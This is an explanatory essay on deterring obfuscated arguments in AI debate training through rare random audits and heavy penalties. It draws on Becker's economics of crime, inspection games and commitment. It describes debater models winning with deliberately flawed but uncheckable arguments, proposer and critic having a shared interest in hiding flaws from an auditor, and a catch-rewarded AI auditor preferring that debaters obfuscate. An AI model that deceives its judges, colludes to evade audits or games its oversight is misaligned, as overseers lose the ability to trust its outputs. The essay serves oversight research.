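# Deterrence through rare audits and severe penalties when training AI debaters

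## The problem that audits and penalties are meant to solve

AI debate is a method for training an AI system whose work its supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about the answer to a question, and a judge less capable than either of them decides who argued better. The judge may be a person or an AI model standing in for one, and the verdict determines each debater's reward. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to systems that can do more than their supervisors.

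When AI models are trained by debate, a debater can sometimes win with a long argument for a false conclusion because nobody, including the opponent, can find the flaw in the argument. One possible remedy, taken from the economics of law enforcement, is to examine a small random sample of arguments very thoroughly and punish any hidden flaw so heavily that debaters gain nothing on average by hiding flaws. Economists have studied this trade-off between rare inspection and severe punishment in people and firms for more than fifty years. It is much less clear that the approach carries over to a model that learns by trial and reward.

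### How debate trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In debate, the proposer gives an answer and defends it, the critic attacks it, and the score comes from the judge. Papers often call the proposer and critic Alice and Bob.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic writes a short critique of it. The same model plays both roles under different prompts and is trained on its attempts at both. A smaller model, which stays unchanged throughout training, reads the solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer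 is correct. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest, so a six-to-two verdict in the proposer's favour gives the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results, because debate is for tasks where no key exists.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a game in which honesty is each debater's best strategy, so that training them to play well also trains them to be honest. The simplest version of such a game appears in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024. The proposer writes out every step of its working, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The proposer wins if the step is sound, and otherwise the critic wins. Debate's main attraction is that the judge does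 the same amount of work however long the working is. But the scheme works only if the critic can find the faulty step.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to block them. For instance, they added a structured format and cross-examination to counter evasive or ambiguous debaters. They had no fix for one tactic, which they named the obfuscated argument.

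An obfuscated argument is an argument for a conclusion that both debaters know to be wrong. A few faulty steps make it invalid, but it has so many steps that a naive search is unlikely to find one of them. Neither debater knows where the faulty steps are, because the one who built the argument chose subclaims at each stage that could as easily be true as false. A different line of reasoning may give an honest critic excellent reasons to be sure that the conclusion is false, but the critic can tell the judge only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

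A judge who distrusts every long argument that depends on all its steps punishes true answers that need long proofs, but a judge who accepts such arguments rewards obfuscation. An honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one. Suppose both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument is long and a few errors would invalidate it, and a dishonest critic insists that it contains them. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and another who says the chance is too high. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

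Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Mathematicians can show that it is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but nobody has published its factors. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater reports that a primality test classifies the number as composite, then gives a two-step proof that the test works: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly.

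The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems about as likely to lie below it as above it. The debater then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X, and therefore has none at all. At least one of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably answer that kind of question could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range that contains a factor, which would take roughly a thousand answers.

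The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the primality proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong without knowing which. Breaking both arguments into smaller steps does not help, because each path ends at a small claim that one side calls certain and the other calls probably right. That claim is always right in the honest debater's argument, and in the dishonest debater's argument it is wrong only in the rare case where the path reaches a factor.

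Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would trouble debate in practice. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is real evidence for the proof but very weak evidence for a claim that could only be refuted by factoring. They worried more about their physics problems. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and a judge could not distinguish it from an honest one. The honest arguments were also messy. Two that they published had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often needed at least 99% confidence about a single step to rule for the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

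This evidence comes from a handful of problems and a small group of skilled people. When a reader of the post asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Even so, Buhl and colleagues make the absence of obfuscated arguments a key assumption in their case for debate. They point out that in older versions of the game, where a debater who cannot find a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, obfuscation lets a dishonest debater force a draw. Under the scoring that Kenton and colleagues use, an even split would score 0.5, while a wrong answer with a visible mistake would score near zero. Training on both kinds of attempt would therefore make the obfuscated kind more common.

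### Auditing a few arguments and punishing heavily

Barnes and Christiano observe that with enough computing power to check every step, there would be no need for a clever debate, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a checker could look for flaws. Doing that for every argument in a training run takes too much computation, but doing it for one in a hundred may be feasible. Under the proposed remedy, the debaters finish their arguments without knowing which ones will be audited. The auditor then picks a few at random and examines them in depth. When an audit finds a hidden flaw, the debater who put it there loses far more reward than the flaw could have gained them.

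Random selection alone doesn't make flaws easier to find. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is bad. An auditor could check one random step in every argument, or all 1,000 steps in one argument out of a thousand. Both methods take the same labour on average, and both have a 0.1% chance of catching the flaw in any given argument. A heavy penalty is supposed to make up for this low chance. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

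The following quantities describe any scheme of this kind. The last column gives a small example.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | Gain | Extra reward from an unpunished obfuscated argument, compared with honest play | 1 |
| *a* | Audit probability | Chance that a given argument goes to audit | 1% |
| *d* | Detection probability | Chance that an audit of a flawed argument finds the flaw | 1 |
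| *p* | Catch rate | Chance that a flawed argument goes to audit and the audit finds the flaw: *p* = *a* × *d* | 1% |
| *F* | Penalty | Drop in reward when an audit finds a flaw, compared with the same argument going unpunished | more than 100 |
| *e* | False-alarm rate | Chance that an audit condemns an argument that has no flaw | 0 |

In this example, a debater gains a total of 100 from a hundred obfuscated arguments, and the auditor catches one of them on average, which brings a penalty of *F*. Obfuscation therefore yields *g* − *pF*, or 1 − 0.01*F*, more per argument than honesty does, and this is negative once *F* exceeds 100. If the reward from the verdict alone ranges from 0 to 1, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a gain of 1 is the largest possible, and the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the whole range of ordinary rewards.

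The example makes two assumptions that favor the scheme. The first is that an audit always finds the flaw, which is a lot to assume when the debater who built the argument could not find it. If audits find the flaw only half the time (*d* = 0.5), the catch rate drops to 0.5% and the penalty must exceed 200. If they never find it, no penalty is large enough. The second assumption is that audits never condemn a sound argument. If they condemn 2% of the sound arguments they check (*e* = 2%), one sound argument in 5,000 would receive the full penalty.

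### What researchers have tried so far

Nobody appears to have trained debaters with rare audits and severe penalties. Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to October 2026 found neither an experiment nor a worked-out proposal, though an informal proposal could easily exist on a forum or blog. Kenton and colleagues' set-up does include reward penalties, but they are for overlong critiques and badly formatted output, not for hidden flaws. The main rival remedy changes the rules of debate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the critic assigns probabilities to the proposer's subclaims, and the method works only for arguments whose conclusion does not change much when those probabilities change slightly.

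*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton, is the nearest proposal. It starts from Becker's model of an offender and trains two models on programming problems. A solver writes code or abstains, and an auditor may challenge the code by writing a test that it should fail. The auditor decides when to challenge, so audits are not chosen by lottery. A controller switches between eight tables of rewards during training instead of applying a single heavy penalty. The paper mentions debate only as one way to settle a challenge. The share of problems on which the solver offered wrong code fell from 62% to 29% with the controller, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. Each of these figures comes from one training run, on problems where running the code settles who is right, so they provide little evidence about arguments that are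 hard to check.

The closest experiment used random audits and fines but did not involve debate. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small chat models, of one to two billion parameters, against an automatic scorer that the models could learn to exploit. It audited random responses using more trustworthy scorers and fined the exploitation they found. It also held the audit probability multiplied by the fine rate constant, so by Becker's arithmetic deterrence should have been equal throughout. Yet frequent audits with mild fines improved judged quality more than rare audits with heavy fines. Judges preferred the trained model to its starting point in 66.6% of comparisons without audits, 67.2% when 2% of responses were audited with heavy fines, and 71.4% when 20% were audited with mild fines. The rare heavy fines did roughly halve the share of the reward gain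 that came from exploiting the scorer. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on rare audits, though it comes from small models on a different task.

### A rational chooser and a trained model

Much of the economic work on AI agents treats them as choosers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an AI system as if it were maximising a stable set of preferences, because coherent behaviour can always be described that way. The paper also notes that rewards for AI agents are free and unbounded, which is a large part of why severe penalties are tempting here. A human offender has limited wealth and a limited life, and courts and prisons cost money, whereas subtracting 100 from a reward in a training run costs nothing and is possible however low the reward already is. A chooser that believed the stated rule would give up obfuscation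 as soon as the rule was announced, before any audit took place.

In reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Buhl and colleagues similarly see significant uncertainty about whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model, would reach honest play in debate generally within a realistic amount of training, even where honest play is the best strategy.

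Suppose *a* is 1% and one training step contains fifty obfuscated arguments. In about 60% of such steps, audits miss all fifty, so they all receive the extra reward and the update makes obfuscation more likely. In the other 40% or so, at least one argument gets a score of around −100. Honesty has the higher average reward, which would be enough to persuade a rational chooser. But the model is trained through individual updates, most of which favour obfuscation here, so deterrence depends on whether a few very large corrections can outweigh them.

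## Setting the penalty for a rational debater

A rational debater, in the economist's sense, knows the audit rule and writes whichever argument has the highest expected reward. Training may not produce such a debater, but the penalty that would deter one is easy to calculate, so a designer can start with it.

### When obfuscation stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. (Utility is the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome.) On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and nobody has to explain them by a special kind of motive. Suppose an offence brings income *Y*, the courts convict with probability *p*, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum *f*. The expected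 utility of the offence is then

*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*).

Raising either *p* or *f* lowers this figure and so makes the offence less attractive.

For a debater that cares only about its average reward, the utility of a reward is the reward itself, and the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Let *Y* be the reward from an unpunished obfuscated argument, and replace *f* with the penalty *F*. If an honest argument would have earned *H*, the debater gives up obfuscation once *Y* − *pF* falls below *H*. Since *Y* − *H* is the gain *g*, and *p* = *a* × *d*, the condition for deterrence is

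*a* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

Doubling the number of audits, their success rate or the penalty has the same effect on this debater.

A penalty *F* that only equals the gain *g* is therefore not enough, because the debater still gains on average from obfuscation unless audits catch every flaw. Cutting a flawed argument's reward from 1 to 0 works slightly better when an honest argument would have earned 0.5, because the debater then risks losing 1 to gain 0.5. Even so, audits would have to catch more than half of all flawed arguments.

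Becker would allow offences that are worth more to the offender than they cost anyone else, and would set the fine equal to the harm done if conviction were certain and free. For uncertain detection, Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a reprint of a 1970 article, adds the cost of enforcement to the harm and divides the sum by the probability of detection. An offender who gains enough can pay such a fine and carry on. A designer of debate training wants no obfuscated arguments, however much the debater gains from them, so the penalty should depend on that gain. The gain is also easier to work with than the harm, because it cannot exceed the range of the verdict reward, whereas nobody knows how to put a number on the harm from a misleading argument.

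The penalty should be set by the largest gain available from obfuscation, not the average gain. Suppose obfuscation gains the debater 0.3 on most questions but 0.8 on a few, and the catch rate is 1%. A penalty of 50 then gives an expected loss of 0.5 per flawed argument, so the debater will be honest on most questions and obfuscate on the few where it gains 0.8.

### Why the cheapest rule is so extreme

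To choose between frequent and severe punishment, Becker adds up what crime costs society:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*.

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the net damage they do, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of the punishments. Its coefficient *b* is above 1 for imprisonment, which hurts the prisoner and also costs the public money for guards and buildings. For fines, *b* is about zero because someone else receives what the offender pays. It is also about zero for penalties in training.

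If the enforcer halves *p* and doubles *f*, a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about averages, faces the same expected punishment and commits the same number of offences. Damage stays the same, but enforcement costs less. The enforcer can repeat this step indefinitely, saving money each time, so the cheapest policy has a probability of conviction close to zero and an enormous punishment.

The table applies this to debate with *g* = 1. As in the earlier example, each argument has 1,000 steps, and an audit checks every step and never misses a flaw.

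| Catch rate (*p*) | Penalty needed (*F*) | Steps audited per argument, on average | Chance of at least one catch in 100 flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 10 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | more than 100 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.1% | more than 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.01% | more than 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

In the bottom row, auditing takes a tenth of the labour a judge would need to check a single step of every argument. Raising the penalty takes no extra labour, so a designer who is unsure of *d* could add a wide safety margin to *F*. With a rational debater, this would do no harm as long as no sound argument ever fails an audit.

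In *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, Kaplow (1989) studies acts that society would ideally stop altogether, such as tax evasion. Obfuscation belongs in this category. Kaplow finds that if fines have no upper limit, a vanishingly small chance of a correspondingly high fine deters everyone at negligible cost, so nobody ever pays it. Kaplow calls the case without a limit "admittedly unrealistic" for people, but it is much more realistic for a score in a training run. So if debaters were rational choosers, they might be the best subjects yet found for Becker's policy. Most of the economists' reasons for avoiding such an extreme policy concern things that human offenders have and debaters may lack.

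### Attitudes to risk

A risk-averse person would rather lose a small sum for certain than face a gamble with the same average loss, and a rare, heavy fine is such a gamble. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, were the first to show that risk aversion can make the best fine much lower than the highest possible one. As Kaplow describes it, their argument concerns acts such as breach of contract, which sometimes benefit the person responsible more than they harm others. People should go ahead in those cases, but they then bear the risk of a large fine. Smaller fines with more frequent enforcement would reduce that risk.

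Becker reaches the opposite conclusion from the same assumption. If offenders dislike risk, a rare heavy punishment deters them more than a frequent mild one with the same average, which strengthens the case for rare punishment. In an example from Kaplow's paper with a maximum fine of 13 and a gain of 1, deterring a risk-neutral person requires a catch rate of about 7.7% (one in thirteen), but about 3.9% is enough for the risk-averse people in the example.

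The two conclusions differ because Becker's sum of social costs leaves out the burden of living with risk, while Polinsky, Shavell and Kaplow count it. This burden matters only if some people remain undeterred. In another of Kaplow's examples, a tenth of the population gains so much from the offence that stopping them would cost too much. They keep offending and facing fines, so the best fine is 9.84, although the law could impose about 11.9.

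I don't want to overstate how much of this carries over.

Standard reinforcement learning aims to raise average reward, so a debater that maximized it would be risk-neutral. Designers also do not normally count a debater's exposure to risk as a harm. The closest counterpart to the people who should go ahead anyway is an honest debater with a long argument that an audit might wrongly condemn.

A preference for risk would be a more serious problem. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders prefer risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments, and the best probability of conviction is then no longer close to zero. The equivalent for a debater would be a penalty whose effect grows more slowly than its size. Suppose a penalty of *F* deterred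 the debater only as much as a loss of the square root of *F* should. To outweigh a gain of 1, the penalty would have to exceed 100 at a catch rate of 10%, 10,000 at 1%, and a million at 0.1%. A debater that maximises raw reward would not behave like this, but any stage of training that shrinks large scores before they reach the model could have the same result.

### Limits on the size of the penalty

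Fines cannot take more than an offender has. Kaplow notes that some limit always exists in practice, and that a limit is enough to change the conclusions fundamentally. If the largest possible penalty is *F*max, the audit probability has to exceed

*g* ÷ (*d* × *F*max),

and no increase in severity can make up for a lower one.

Debaters can't run out of money, but the training software may still limit the penalty, for instance through reward clipping, which replaces any score beyond a set bound with the bound itself. If clipping limits the penalty to 10 and audits find half the flaws, the designer must audit more than 20% of arguments to deter a gain of 1, which means checking over 200 steps per argument on average. If the designer overlooked the limit and relied on the bottom row of the table, the expected penalty would be only 0.001, a thousandth of the gain.

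A very heavy penalty can also make punishment less likely. Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and points out that English courts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalty for less serious crimes, although the law allowed it. An auditor might likewise demand more certainty before reporting a flaw if the penalty is 1,000 rather than 100. If this reduced the detection probability from 50% to 4%, the expected penalty for an audited argument with a flaw would fall from 50 to 40, even though the penalty itself is ten times larger. Designers can guard against this by asking the auditor only whether the argument has a flaw, without revealing the consequences of the answer.

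### Keeping small flaws cheaper than large ones

Stigler objects that maximal penalties remove marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser offence rather than a greater one. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000. If it executes people for minor assault, it has no harsher penalty left to discourage murder.

If every flaw carries the same penalty, a rational debater that cannot play honestly may prefer a large flaw to a small one. A sufficiently large penalty makes the debater avoid flaws of every size when honest play is available, but the rules may assign it a false conclusion to defend, or it may realise halfway through that its argument has a gap. Suppose the catch rate is 1% and the penalty is 200, so that the expected penalty is 2. A small flaw that gains 0.2 leaves the debater 1.8 worse off, while a large flaw that gains 1 leaves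 it only 1 worse off. If the debater has to include one of them, it will choose the large one.

Stigler's remedy is to make the expected penalty rise at least as fast as the gain. With a penalty of 200 times the gain, the debater's expected net loss is 0.2 from the small flaw and 1 from the large one, so the small flaw is the better choice. The number of flaws also matters, because if an audit checks every step and the penalty is the same for one flaw or ten, adding nine flaws to the first doesn't raise the expected penalty.

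Grading penalties in this way takes more work, because an auditor has to judge how much the conclusion depended on the faulty step as well as whether the step was faulty. The extra work seems worthwhile where debaters must sometimes defend false answers, and less so where they can always choose an honest argument. A designer can get part of the same effect by varying the chance of an audit, much as Stigler expects the state to pursue people who commit larger crimes more persistently.

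### Auditing some claims more than others

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out how to spread audits over claims of different value. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people whose countable assets are below 2,000 dollars. In the model, each claimant has a private type, such as a level of assets, and may report it falsely. Higher reported types bring larger payments. The agency commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible report, unlike the inspector in economists' inspection games, who makes no such commitment. Claimants then respond in their own interest. If several stable patterns of response are possible, the agency plans for the one that is worst for it.

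In a small example from the paper, half the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the larger amount is 4. If the audit probability is *p*, a claimant entitled to 1 can tell the truth and receive 1, or lie and expect 2 − 4*p*. The claimant does better by lying when *p* is below 25% and by telling the truth when it is above. This is Becker's condition with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4. At exactly 25% these claimants are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie. The agency therefore has to keep *p* above 25%, but no value is best because it can always save a little by moving closer to 25%.

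The main result is a fast method for finding a rule as close to the best one as the agency likes. Its running time grows with the square of the number of types. The method searches a short list of rules that make different lies almost equally profitable. If a false claim earns *pay* and carries a penalty *pen*, auditing it with probability (*pay* − *u*) ÷ *pen* gives the liar an expected gain of *u*.

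The same formula could guide audits in debate. Suppose the penalty is 50, an honest argument would earn 0.2, and audits always catch obfuscation. An obfuscated argument that wins every vote then earns less on average than an honest one if the audit probability is just above 1.6%. For one that wins half the votes, just over 0.6% is enough, so auditing both at the higher rate would waste effort on the second.

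Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never leaves the agency worse off. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audits without changing any claimant's incentives, and so spend less on auditing. This extends Becker's argument to many types of claimant and pessimistic assumptions about their behaviour. The result holds both for the agency's own finances, which include the penalties it collects, and for total social welfare, in which payments and penalties cancel out. The welfare version fits training better, because a designer cares about accurate arguments and the cost of audits but gains nothing from the reward that a debater loses.

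The paper's assumptions favor the auditor: every penalty is at least as large as the payment for the false claim, every audit of a false claim exposes it, and truthful claimants never pay a penalty. The paper leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem, and this is the main difficulty for debate. If audits caught a known, constant fraction of false claims, the result would still hold, because the designer could raise the penalty to compensate. But checking a claimant's bank balance is very different from searching for an error that the debater who made it cannot find. In some of the paper's simulations, the agency does best to let some claimants lie, because stopping them would take too many audits. A designer could face the same choice if audits take a lot of resources and the penalty is capped.

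### Who receives the penalty

Debate is usually a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. If the designer keeps the game zero-sum, a penalty that takes 100 from the proposer's score also adds 100 to the critic's. Otherwise, the penalty can lower the proposer's score without changing the critic's.

The economics paper *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky, 1979) discusses giving the fine to private parties to encourage them to discover and report harmful behaviour, such as antitrust violations and air pollution. The critic would be a private enforcer of this kind.

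A bounty is useful only if the critic can influence the audit. When a lottery chooses which arguments to audit and the auditor works alone, the critic receives the bounty regardless of what it wrote, so a rational critic has no reason to search harder. When the critic can request an audit or direct the auditor to a particular step, the bounty gives it an incentive to search, but also an incentive to make accusations.

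Suppose the critic believes that a requested audit will condemn the argument with probability *q*, and that it loses *c* if the accusation fails. It expects to gain by accusing when *qF* exceeds (1 − *q*)*c*. With a bounty *F* of 100 and a penalty *c* of 1, it should accuse whenever *q* is above about 1%. Even a critic who is 95% sure that the audit will clear the argument expects to gain about 4 by accusing, which is four times the most it could earn from the verdict. Critics would therefore accuse almost every argument, and their accusations would no longer help the auditor decide where to look. They would also gain by making sound arguments look faulty. Raising the penalty for failed accusations to 100 would deter critics from accusing unless *q* exceeded one half, but it would expose honest critics to the same heavy penalties as dishonest proposers.

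The size of the bounty also affects which flaws critics look for. Stigler complains that enforcement agencies pursue many easy cases to improve their records instead of pursuing the offenders who do the most damage. A critic who earns the same bounty for any flaw has a similar incentive to look for trivial ones.

Deducting the penalty from one debater without giving it to the other removes these motives, but the game is then no longer zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players cannot both gain by cooperating. Once an audit can reduce their combined reward, the proposer and critic have a shared interest in hiding flaws from the auditor. A bounty has a different weakness, since transferring the penalty from one debater to the other would not deter them if they cared about their combined reward.

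The bounty can be much smaller than the penalty, however. The proposer could lose 100 for a faulty step, while the critic earns 1 for naming a step that the audit finds faulty and loses 1 for naming one it finds sound. The critic would then expect to gain from an accusation only if it thought the step was more likely faulty than sound, and its reward would stay on the same scale as the payoff from the verdict.

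## Committing to random audits

The calculations so far assume a fixed audit probability. But audits take money and labour, and once debaters are honest, audits find nothing. An auditor free to choose would then stop auditing. A rational debater would foresee this and go back to obfuscating.

Game theorists study this problem in inspection games, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the suspected fault is a choice made by the inspected party rather than a product of nature.

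### The game without a fixed rule

For a single argument, the debater chooses whether to make it honest or obfuscated, and the auditor chooses whether to audit it. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. An audit lowers the auditor's payoff by *c*. An obfuscated argument does damage *B* unless an audit catches it, so *B* is also the value of a catch. The table shows the debater's reward relative to honest play and uses *g* = 1, *d* = 0.5, *F* = 100, *c* = 1 and *B* = 20.

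| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | Debater 0; auditor 0 | Debater *g* = 1; auditor −*B* = −20 |
| Audit | Debater 0; auditor −*c* = −1 | Debater *g* − *dF* = −49; auditor −*c* − (1 − *d*)*B* = −11 |

In the game's only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the debater and the auditor both choose at random. If the debater is always honest, the auditor does better by not auditing. But if the auditor never audits, the debater does better by obfuscating. Audits then become worthwhile, which makes honesty the better choice again.

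The audit probability must leave the debater indifferent. Obfuscation earns *g* − *adF* on average and honesty earns 0, so the two are equal when

*a* = *g* ÷ (*dF*).

This is Becker's condition for deterrence, at its boundary. The obfuscation rate, *r*, must likewise leave the auditor indifferent. An audit costs *c*, and with probability *r* × *d* it saves *B*, so auditing just breaks even when

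*r* = *c* ÷ (*dB*).

With the numbers in the table, the auditor checks 2% of all arguments and the debater obfuscates in 10%. The auditor loses 2 per argument on average.

Both formulas assume that an audit is worth its cost when the argument is certain to be obfuscated (*dB* > *c*). If an audit cost 12 instead of 1, the auditor would spend 12 to save 10 on average, even against a debater that always obfuscated, so it would never audit, and no penalty would deter the debater. This is quite plausible in training, where checking a thousand steps takes a lot of work and one bad argument among many thousands may do little damage.

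### Tsebelis's paradox

If the designer doubles the penalty to 200, the equilibrium audit probability falls to 1%, but the obfuscation rate stays at 10% because *F* does not appear in the formula for *r*. The auditor's average loss also stays at 2. Around 1990, the political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to argue that heavier penalties reduce policing and leave crime unchanged.

The conclusion contradicts Becker's because Becker assumes that the enforcer chooses a probability of conviction and sticks to it while offenders respond. In Tsebelis's analysis, the police respond too, and they enforce the law less when a heavier penalty makes people behave better. Only the auditor's costs and benefits affect obfuscation in this version. Halving the cost of an audit, or doubling its detection probability or the value of a catch, cuts the obfuscation rate from 10% to 5%.

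One reply to the paradox is that it holds only once the penalty is large enough for some feasible audit rate to deter. With *d* = 0.5, a penalty below 2 cannot outweigh a gain of 1 even if the auditor checks everything, so every argument is obfuscated. Raising the penalty past 2 brings obfuscation down to 10%. A limit on audits raises this threshold. If the auditor can check no more than 1% of arguments, a penalty of 100 deters nobody, while any penalty above 200 brings obfuscation down to 10%. A designer who starts from a weak penalty therefore has good reason to raise it.

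A second reply is that the value of a catch, *B*, may depend on the penalty, *F*. In training, a catch is useful largely because the lower reward changes the model. If a larger penalty changes the model more, *B* rises with *F* and obfuscation falls. The effect could also go the other way, as with Becker's juries, who were reluctant to convict when the punishment was severe.

The paradox also describes only the equilibrium, not how the two sides reach it. If the penalty doubles while the auditor keeps checking 2% of arguments, the expected penalty for obfuscation is 2 and the gain is 1, so the debater obfuscates less. Obfuscation rises again only after the auditor notices that audits are finding less and checks fewer arguments. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, reviews the use of the game as a model of crime and analyses a case closer to training, in which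 one inspector with a long horizon faces a population of short-sighted, boundedly rational offenders. The inspector then has to steer the rate of offending over time.

However, higher penalties do not always reduce offending when enforcement adjusts slowly. Dilmé and Garrett (2015), in *Residual Deterrence*, model a regulator that finds it costly to move enforcement resources from one task to another. In their model, higher penalties lead the regulator to inspect less, and long-run average offending rises.

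### Announcing the audit rate first

A designer's most useful response is to change the order of play. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966), the inspector publicly commits to an inspection probability before the other side chooses. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

In the example, the auditor announces an audit rate slightly above 2%. An obfuscated argument now earns a little less than an honest one on average, so a rational debater never obfuscates. The auditor's only remaining loss comes from carrying out the audits.

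| | Arguments audited | Arguments obfuscated | Auditor's average loss per argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, *F* = 100 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| No commitment, *F* = 200 | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| Commitment, *F* = 100 | just over 2% | 0% | about 0.02 |
| Commitment, *F* = 200 | just over 1% | 0% | about 0.01 |

The auditor does almost exactly as many audits as before, but its loss is about a hundred times smaller because it has given up the option to stop auditing. Commitment also makes a heavier penalty useful again, as the last row shows.

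In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves the general result for any two-by-two game with this circular pattern of preferences in which the inspector is better off when the other side complies. The other side violates below a critical inspection probability, complies above it, and is indifferent at it. Maschler postulated that the other side complies when indifferent. Von Stengel derives this from the equilibrium, because the inspector could otherwise secure compliance by adding an arbitrarily small amount to the probability. Das and colleagues assumed that it violates at this point, which is why their benefits agency had to stay above 25%. The difference is negligible for a designer.

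The condition that the inspector prefers compliance is important. Suppose the auditor is itself an AI model that receives a reward of 20 for each catch, a penalty of 1 for each audit and no penalty when it misses a flaw. If it could choose the announced audit rate, it would pick one just under 2%, because the debater would then obfuscate every argument and give it plenty to catch. The developer should therefore set the rate, not an auditor whose reward depends on catches. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the auditor decides when to challenge, so the set-up is closer to the game without commitment.

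False alarms raise the critical rate because honest arguments also lose reward in audits. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the auditor in the example would have to check about 2.1% of arguments instead of 2%. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections over time in which false alarms can occur, and find that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure in advance still leads the other side to comply.

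Economists have begun to apply commitment to AI systems. Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a paper about a principal (the party delegating the work) who cannot punish a possibly misaligned AI, but can test it without letting it know whether a task is real. By committing to a testing mechanism, the principal can screen out a misaligned system during tests and also discipline its behaviour in deployment. A principal who cannot commit can still screen. Similarly, an auditor of AI debaters can find some obfuscated arguments and learn how common they are without making a commitment, but must commit to bring the rate to zero.

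Bergemann and colleagues' work on mechanism design is less relevant to this problem. According to Envisioning's *Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026), their framework looks for rules that make an agent honest and obedient when its preferences and capabilities are unknown. Mechanism design normally assumes that whoever sets the rules will keep them, but with audits that assumption is in doubt.

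### The temptation to stop

Suppose a training run will produce 100,000 arguments and the developer audits 2% of them. It pays for about 2,000 audits, and if the scheme works, the auditors find nothing. Someone will eventually ask why the team is still paying for audits. By the figures in the example, stopping them at the start would save 2,000, and a hundred uncaught obfuscated arguments would wipe out that saving. But the saving is immediate and appears in a budget, while the damage comes later and may go unnoticed.

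A clean record can also mean that debaters have stopped obfuscating, which is a reason to keep auditing, or that audits are missing the flaws, which is a reason to improve the audits.

*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, analyses repeated dealings between one party and an inspector who cannot commit to a checking policy in advance. In each period a sender privately tells the truth or deceives, and a receiver (the inspector) openly trusts or checks. A check always reveals a deception. Neither side is sure of the other, since the sender may be a type that is always honest and the receiver may be a type that always checks.

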